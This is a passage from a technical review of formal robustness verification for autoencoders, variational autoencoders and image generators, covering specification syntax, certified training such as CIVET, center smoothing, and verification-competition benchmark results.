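(assert (and (<= -0.1 (- V[1] X[1])) (<= (- V[1] X[1]) 0.1)))
(assert (or (>= (- W[0] Y[0]) 0.15) (>= (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.15)))
```

The answer is "unsat" because the average moves by at most 0.1. This stability holds for every possible input, not just those near one test image. The `equal-to` line specifies that both declarations refer to the same network.

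A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights. With it, a user could check that rounding an autoencoder's weights to save memory barely changes the images it produces. The keyword `declare-hidden` names a value inside the network, such as the latent code. It is useful when one condition involves both the code and the reconstruction. To check only that the code is stable, a user can remove the decoder and verify the encoder by itself.

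In the new version, a user can specify fidelity without a skip connection, because a condition can contain $Y_i-X_i$. The grammar also allows multiplication, so a user can write the MSE as a sum of products. However, solvers don't have to support nonlinear arithmetic, multiple networks or hidden values, though a standard command lets them report which features they support. Added layers are therefore still the safer way to express the MSE.

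Evidence from the competition is encouraging but limited so far. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 regular benchmarks had a 2.0 version, and that tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered something unknown. Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 instances each, exist only in the new version. α,β-CROWN had the top score on every extended benchmark, so at least one leading tool can handle some of the new constructs.

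### Does the bottleneck make the bounds tighter?

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code. This may make verification easier, depending on the property being verified and where the perturbation enters the network.

The bottleneck blocks some perturbations completely. In the averaging network, raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the code unchanged. A network that passes 784 pixels through 32 numbers is insensitive to very small changes in at least 752 independent directions around almost any image. Perturbations in those directions cannot reach the output, which helps stability but hurts fidelity, because the input changes and the reconstruction does not. For example, the averaging network has its worst error against $x'$ at the input (1.1, 0.7), where the reconstruction has not moved at all.

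To compute bounds, a verifier has to propagate a pixel perturbation through the wide layers of the encoder and then those of the decoder. Unstable neurons in these layers cause relaxation error whatever the size of the code, and any looseness in the bounds on the code can spread to every reconstructed pixel.

A verifier might bound each entry of the code separately, then check the decoder using only those bounds. This loses the connections between entries, as intervals did in the toy classifier. Suppose the code consists of that network's two sums, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and the decoder returns half their total, which is $x_1$. Using the separate ranges of the two entries puts the output in [−2, 2], which is twice as wide as its true range. Backward substitution through the whole network gives the exact range.

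Le and colleagues measured a loss of this kind. In their radio system, an error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all $k$ complex numbers of the code by the same unknown angle. Giving each real and imaginary part its own interval takes $2k$ intervals and includes cases where the numbers rotate by different angles. Le and colleagues instead added a network layer that applies the rotation, using only two inputs to describe it, its real and imaginary parts. For their large decoder, this lowered the median certified error bound by 41%, from 0.46 to 0.27.

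Starting at the code left few inputs to perturb, but the bounds depended more on the decoder's weights and were still too loose to be useful. The decoder's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the code, was estimated to be at most 215.6. A shift of length 0.01 in the code could therefore move the image by a Euclidean distance of about 2.2. The certified mean absolute error was above 1 at every noise level tested, which is uninformative because pixels between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. Training with a penalty on the constant reduced the estimate to 25.5 and the certified error to 0.08.

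The bottleneck is most useful to a verifier when the specification is about codes. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) puts a decoder in front of a controller, so the verifier searches a low-dimensional set of codes instead of a set of images. LinearizeNN uses an image generator in the same way. Its controller takes camera images, but the combined network has only four inputs, few enough to make splitting the input ranges practical. However, the proof covers only images that the decoder or generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

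## What has been proved about autoencoders?

Researchers have applied several classifier verification methods to autoencoders, including set propagation, certified training and smoothing. The resulting guarantees mostly cover small networks, and those for variational autoencoders hold only with a stated probability. Standard verifiers work best on generators, which build an image from a few numbers.

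### A sensor signal with a spike

Pal and Johnson explicitly based their work on the verification of image classifiers. They considered only autoencoders that return a reconstruction. Engineers can also use an autoencoder for classification by replacing the trained decoder with a classification layer, but the result is close to an ordinary classifier.

Pal and Johnson's network is part of a control system developed with researchers at the Technical University of Munich. A sensor records a signal, the autoencoder cleans it, and a controller acts on the result. Voltage spikes in the sensor can distort the signal and make the controller malfunction. The network has two encoder layers, one layer that produces the latent code, and two decoder layers. Pal and Johnson used 2,057 signals for training and 363 for testing, each with 100 time points. They made faulty inputs by adding one spike at a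 random time to each test signal.

Pal and Johnson call their input set a Signalstar. It is an ImageStar with signals in place of images: a central signal plus weighted generator signals. If a spike affects only one time point, a single generator is enough, with a 1 at that point and zeros elsewhere. NNV passes the set through the layers, splitting it where an activation function requires this, and computes lower and upper limits for the output at each time point. Pal and Johnson then compare these limits with a tolerance band around the undisturbed signal.

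In Tumlin and colleagues' general definition of NNV's star sets, an ImageStar differs from an ordinary star set only in that its numbers are arranged as an image. In a Signalstar they are arranged as a list again, so it is an ordinary star set. The main change from classifier verification is the output condition.

Pal and Johnson propose two measures of success:

- Percentage robustness is the share of time points at which the output limits stay inside the band.
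- The un-robustness grade is the largest distance between the undisturbed signal and an output limit, divided by the tolerance. A grade above 1 means that the output may leave the band.

They report that, for one sample signal, the output stays inside the band at all 100 time points with a tolerance of 0.0389, and at 95 of them with a tolerance of 0.0233. The largest deviation is at time point 96, where the output can fall to 0.6695.

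Pal and Johnson calculate a grade of 1.55 for the narrower band, but the calculation doesn't match their definition. They give 0.7057 as the lower edge of the band and measure the deviation from there:

$$\frac{0.7057-0.6695}{0.0233}\approx1.55.$$

The definition measures the grade from the signal, which would be one tolerance higher, at 0.7290, giving a grade of about 2.55. A grade measured from the edge of the band would be above zero as soon as the output left the band, so 1 would no longer be the dividing line.

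However, a grade of 2.55 contradicts another of their results. At that grade, the output can fall 0.0595 below the signal, which would also take it outside the wider band. A mislabeled number would explain both problems. If 0.7057 is the value of the signal, the output can fall only 0.0362 below it. The grade is then 1.55 by the definition and 0.93 for the wider band, which agrees with the reported result.

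### How much one signal shows

The example shows that NNV can bound an autoencoder's output at every time point, and that the verification result depends on the tolerance. It does not show how often this autoencoder recovers from a spike, because Pal and Johnson give no verification results for the other 362 test signals. They also do not state how high the spikes in the input set can be.

The 95% result does not prove the recovery property for the narrower band, because a single value outside its range may cause a controller to malfunction.

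Pal and Johnson describe their work as the first formal verification approach for autoencoders and, more narrowly, as the first reachability analysis of one. The broader claim is hard to defend because their paper appeared in 2022, in the proceedings of a 2021 workshop, and *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* had been public since February 2021. In *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) also credit a 2021 paper by Berrada and colleagues with a general certification method that covers variational autoencoders. Neither earlier work is a reachability analysis, so neither contradicts the narrower claim.

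NNV has no separate feature for autoencoders. Tumlin and colleagues' overview of the networks and sets that NNV supports lists neither autoencoders nor Signalstars, but the tool can still analyse an autoencoder built from supported layers.

### When the code is random

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, draws its latent code at random. For each input, the encoder computes a mean and standard deviation for every entry of the code, and the network draws each entry from the normal distribution with these values. The decoder turns the code into an image without further randomness. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises code distributions that differ from a fixed one, usually the standard normal distribution. After training, users can draw a code from that fixed distribution and decode it into a new image.

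The same input therefore gives a slightly different reconstruction each time, even without an attack. So guarantees for VAEs usually take the form "for every perturbation in the set, the reconstruction is acceptable with at least this probability". These guarantees cover even the worst perturbation in the set, but only if the attacker chooses it without knowing the random draw of the code.

Two attacks are common. A latent space attack changes the image so that its code distribution resembles that of a different image, and the decoder then produces that other image. A maximum damage attack moves the reconstruction as far as possible from the original reconstruction.

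### Limits set before training

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* obtains its guarantee from the limits $b$ and $a$ on how fast the mean code and the decoder's output can change. The previous section gave the resulting probability bound for fixed standard deviations σ. Its proof has two main steps:

1. Bound the average squared distance between the codes of the clean and the perturbed image. If the two codes are drawn independently, it is at most $b^2\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+2\lVert\sigma\rVert_2^2$. The paper uses a 4 in place of the 2, which is looser but still valid.
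2. Multiply by $a^2$ to bound the average squared distance between the reconstructions. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$.

Solving the bound for the perturbation gives a margin. If the reconstruction must stay within distance $r$ with probability greater than $p$, the guarantee holds for every perturbation with

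$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\frac1b\sqrt{(1-p)\frac{r^2}{a^2}-4\lVert\sigma\rVert_2^2}.$$

For $a=2$, $b=1$, $r=2$ and $\lVert\sigma\rVert_2=0.1$, the margin is 0.68 for a required probability of 50% and 0.24 for 90%. This bound gives no guarantee for required probabilities of 96% or more. The paper also derives a second bound, which is tighter in some cases. For a code with only two entries, the second bound raises the guaranteed probability for a perturbation of length 0.5 from 71% to 95%.

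The input does not appear in the formula, so the margin holds for every image. The developer chooses $a$, $b$ and σ before training, and so can calculate the margin in advance. In experiments on MNIST, the limits $a$ and $b$ affected the estimated margins much more than σ did.

Strict limits can reduce the quality of the reconstructions. If two clean images are a distance $D$ apart, the reconstructions from their mean codes are at most $abD$ apart. When $ab$ is well below 1, the reconstructions are therefore more alike than the original images.

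### CIVET

Xu and colleagues wanted certified VAEs without such built-in limits. Their method, CIVET, applies the certified training of classifiers to a network with a random code. For each training image, it bounds the worst reconstruction error as follows:

1. Pass the ε-ball around the image through the encoder with interval bound propagation. This gives a range for the mean and the standard deviation of each code entry.
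2. Choose a box of codes that contains the random code with at least a set probability, such as 95%, whichever image in the ε-ball was the input. Xu and colleagues call this box a support set.
3. Pass the box through the decoder with interval bound propagation and bound the error there.

The decoder is deterministic, so the error bound holds whenever the code is in the box, which happens with at least the chosen probability. Training then adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce the bound.

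Suppose a code has one entry, whose mean is between 0.4 and 0.6 and whose standard deviation is at most 0.1. A box from 0.235 to 0.765 contains the code with a probability of at least 95%. If the code has 32 such entries, each must fall in its range with a probability of about 99.84% for all of them to do so together with a probability of 95%. Each range then widens to between 0.105 and 0.895. A longer code therefore gives the decoder a larger box, which makes the decoder's bounds looser.

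Training on one large box can make the loss too pessimistic. CIVET therefore normally uses three boxes, for probabilities of 65%, 80% and 95%, and gives the error on the smallest box the most weight.

Xu and colleagues tested CIVET on the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 10,000 images each. The encoder and decoder each have three convolutional layers and one linear layer, and the code has 32 numbers for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10. The table gives mean squared errors. Certified errors hold with a probability of at least 95%, and the last column shows the error under the more damaging of the two attacks.

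| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean error | Certified error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial examples | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0102 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0078 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | adversarial examples | 0.0027 | 0.0972 | 0.0386 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0274 | 0.0261 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial examples | 0.0041 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
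| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial examples | 0.0043 | 0.0760 | 0.0173 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0124 |

CIVET's certified errors are at most 25% above the errors the attacks reached, so these bounds can't be tightened much. For the networks trained on adversarial examples, the certified error is 2.5 to 6 times the attack error. Those networks may be more robust than certified, but the bounds are too loose to tell. As with classifiers, certified training reduces accuracy on clean images.

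CIVET's training compares each reconstruction with the clean image, so its certificates bound how far the reconstruction of a perturbed image can be from the clean one. As a baseline, a network that simply copies its input has a worst squared error of ε², which is 0.01 for ε = 0.1 and 0.09 for ε = 0.3. CIVET's certified errors on MNIST are lower than both, so its networks provably remove some of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, copying has a worst error of 0.00006, far below CIVET's 0.0055. Most of CIVET's error there comes from compressing 3,072 numbers into 64, since its error on clean images is already 0.0049.

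### A wireless test and a comparison

Xu and colleagues also trained a VAE for mobile networks. A base station needs to know how its signals will change on the way to a phone. An existing system, FIRE, predicts this with a VAE so that phones don't have to send measurements back. The VAE makes a prediction instead of reconstructing its input, but the same method applies.

The measure of quality was a signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is better. When an attacker could change the input by up to 25% of its average amplitude, the network trained with CIVET was certified to reach at least 13.88 decibels, compared with 3.17 for the one trained on adversarial examples and −2.35 for the one trained ordinarily. A negative certified value means that the error may be stronger than the signal. Without an attack, CIVET's network reached 15.82 decibels and the ordinary one 17.79.

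The attack results from this test are less reliable than the certified ones. Under attack, the ordinary network reached 5.35 decibels at a perturbation limit of 15%, but 10.16 at 25%. Any perturbation allowed at 15% is also allowed at 25%, so the search at 25% must have missed stronger attacks, unless one of the numbers is misprinted.

Xu and colleagues also compared CIVET with the VAEs from *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*. On CIFAR-10, CIVET's certified errors were a little over half as large (0.0055 against 0.0105 at ε = 2/255, and 0.0153 against 0.0267 at 8/255). On small fully connected MNIST networks, the results were close. CIVET's error was lower at ε = 0.1 (0.0230 against 0.0253) and slightly higher at 0.3 (0.0507 against 0.0486).

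The comparison used the maximum norm, which may disadvantage the older method because that method's limits apply to Euclidean distance. On MNIST, the ε-ball for ε = 0.1 includes perturbations with a Euclidean length of 2.8. CIVET's certificates cover only the ε-balls around the tested images, while the older method's margin covers every input. Training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 took 296 minutes with CIVET, 73 with the older method and 45 with ordinary training. With a single box, CIVET took 86 minutes, and its certified error of 0.0219 was still lower than the older method's.

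### Smoothing an image instead of a label

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier a guarantee by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. Voting does not work for reconstructions, because two noisy copies almost never produce exactly the same image. In *Center Smoothing* (2021), Kumar and Goldstein instead design the smoothed network to return the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies. The method works with any measure of distance between outputs that obeys the triangle inequality.

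Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, and more than 69.1% of the noisy copies of an image give outputs within distance $R$ of the centre. By the same worst-case argument as for classifiers, after a perturbation of length 0.25 or less, more than half of the perturbed image's noisy copies still give outputs within $R$ of the same centre.

The smallest ball for the perturbed image has radius at most $R$. Both balls contain at least half of the perturbed image's outputs, and one contains more than half, so they overlap. The new centre is therefore at most $2R$ from the old one. In practice, a program has to estimate the centre and the share from samples, which loosens the bound and adds a small chance that a certificate is false.

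This is a stability guarantee. As with classifiers, it applies only to the smoothed network, but the network being smoothed can have any architecture. Denoising autoencoders should suit the method well because they are trained on noisy inputs.

### Classifiers tested through a generator

A decoder can also serve as part of a specification, as in the global robustness that Fijalkow and Gupta proposed. If $f$ is the classifier and the generator $G_c$ turns random numbers $z$ into images of class $c$, the condition is

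$$\Pr_z\bigl(f(G_c(z'))=c\ \text{ for all } z' \text{ with } \lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\bigr)\ \ge\ q.$$

Since the perturbation applies to $z$, the image can change in ways that a small ε-ball around the original image would exclude. The definition is only useful if the generator produces realistic and varied images. Five people correctly identified 96 of 100 digits it generated, so we should not expect even a perfect classifier to match every intended label.

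Fijalkow and Gupta measured how often classifiers labeled the generated images correctly. One small network labeled 99.79% of the ordinary test images and 98.89% of the generated ones correctly. Its accuracy on generated images fell to 92.82% when the generator had also learned from rotated, sheared and shifted digits. These figures limit the share of generated images that a verifier could prove robust, because a mislabeled image cannot count as robust.

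Measuring the probability precisely takes tens of thousands of local proofs by their estimate, but far fewer are enough to show that it is high if every proof succeeds. If 300 random inputs are all proved robust, we can be 95% confident that the property holds for at least 99% of inputs, since $0.99^{300}$ is just under 0.05. The small network above would probably fail this test, because it has only a 3.5% chance of labelling all 300 images correctly even when they are unperturbed.

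### Generators in the 2026 competition

The distribution shift benchmark in the verification competition has a similar design. A generator takes an MNIST image and a short code describing a shear, and produces a slanted version of the digit, which a classifier then labels. The combined network has 792 inputs: 784 pixels and eight others that are presumably the code. The verifier must prove that, for a fixed image, the label stays correct for every code in a small ball.

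Ladner and colleagues report that six tools solved all 72 instances in 2026, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight. The baseline SuperSimple proved 53, so bound propagation can prove most of these instances without splitting.

The cGAN benchmark comes closer to testing an autoencoder, but it reverses the usual order by turning a number into an image and then recovering the number. A generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces an image of a road with a vehicle at that distance. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays in a range slightly wider than the range of input distances.

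The eight networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters and produce images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. Some are convolutional and others are vision transformers. The 21 instances had an average time limit of about 17 minutes:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 |
| vibecheck | 8 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 |

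SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers carry no guarantee, reported nine proofs, and two of its answers on this benchmark were wrong.

The specification fails more often than it holds. A counterexample does not show which network caused the failure, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance or the discriminator may have given the wrong output for a correct image. A proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other, and both could be wrong about what a vehicle at 20 metres looks like. Ladner and colleagues do not break the results down by network, so the eight proofs may all concern the smaller networks.

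LinearizeNN, the aircraft benchmark with only four inputs, was easy for most tools. Eight tools that compute guaranteed bounds solved all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other. SuperSimple proved 14, so splitting makes a large difference here.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires verifiers to bound an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the competition results do not show how well the leading verifiers would do this. The previous section described a smoothing certificate for a diffusion-based anomaly detector.

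| Network | Property | Guarantee | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor autoencoder, with Signalstar | recovery within a band | every spike in the input set | results for one signal of 100 time points |
| VAE with built-in limits | stability in Euclidean distance | a chosen minimum probability, for every input and every perturbation within the margin | small fully connected networks for MNIST |
| VAE trained with CIVET | recovery, as a limit on mean squared error | probability of at least 95%, for every image in the ε-ball | 10,000 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
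| Autoencoder with center smoothing | stability in a chosen distance | every perturbation up to a set length, for the smoothed network, with a small chance of error | any network that is practical to run many times |
| Shear generator and classifier | correct label | every code in a ball, for one image at a time | 64 of 72 instances proved, 8 refuted |
| Road-scene generator and discriminator | estimated distance within a range | every distance and noise value in a box | 8 of 21 instances proved, 12 refuted |
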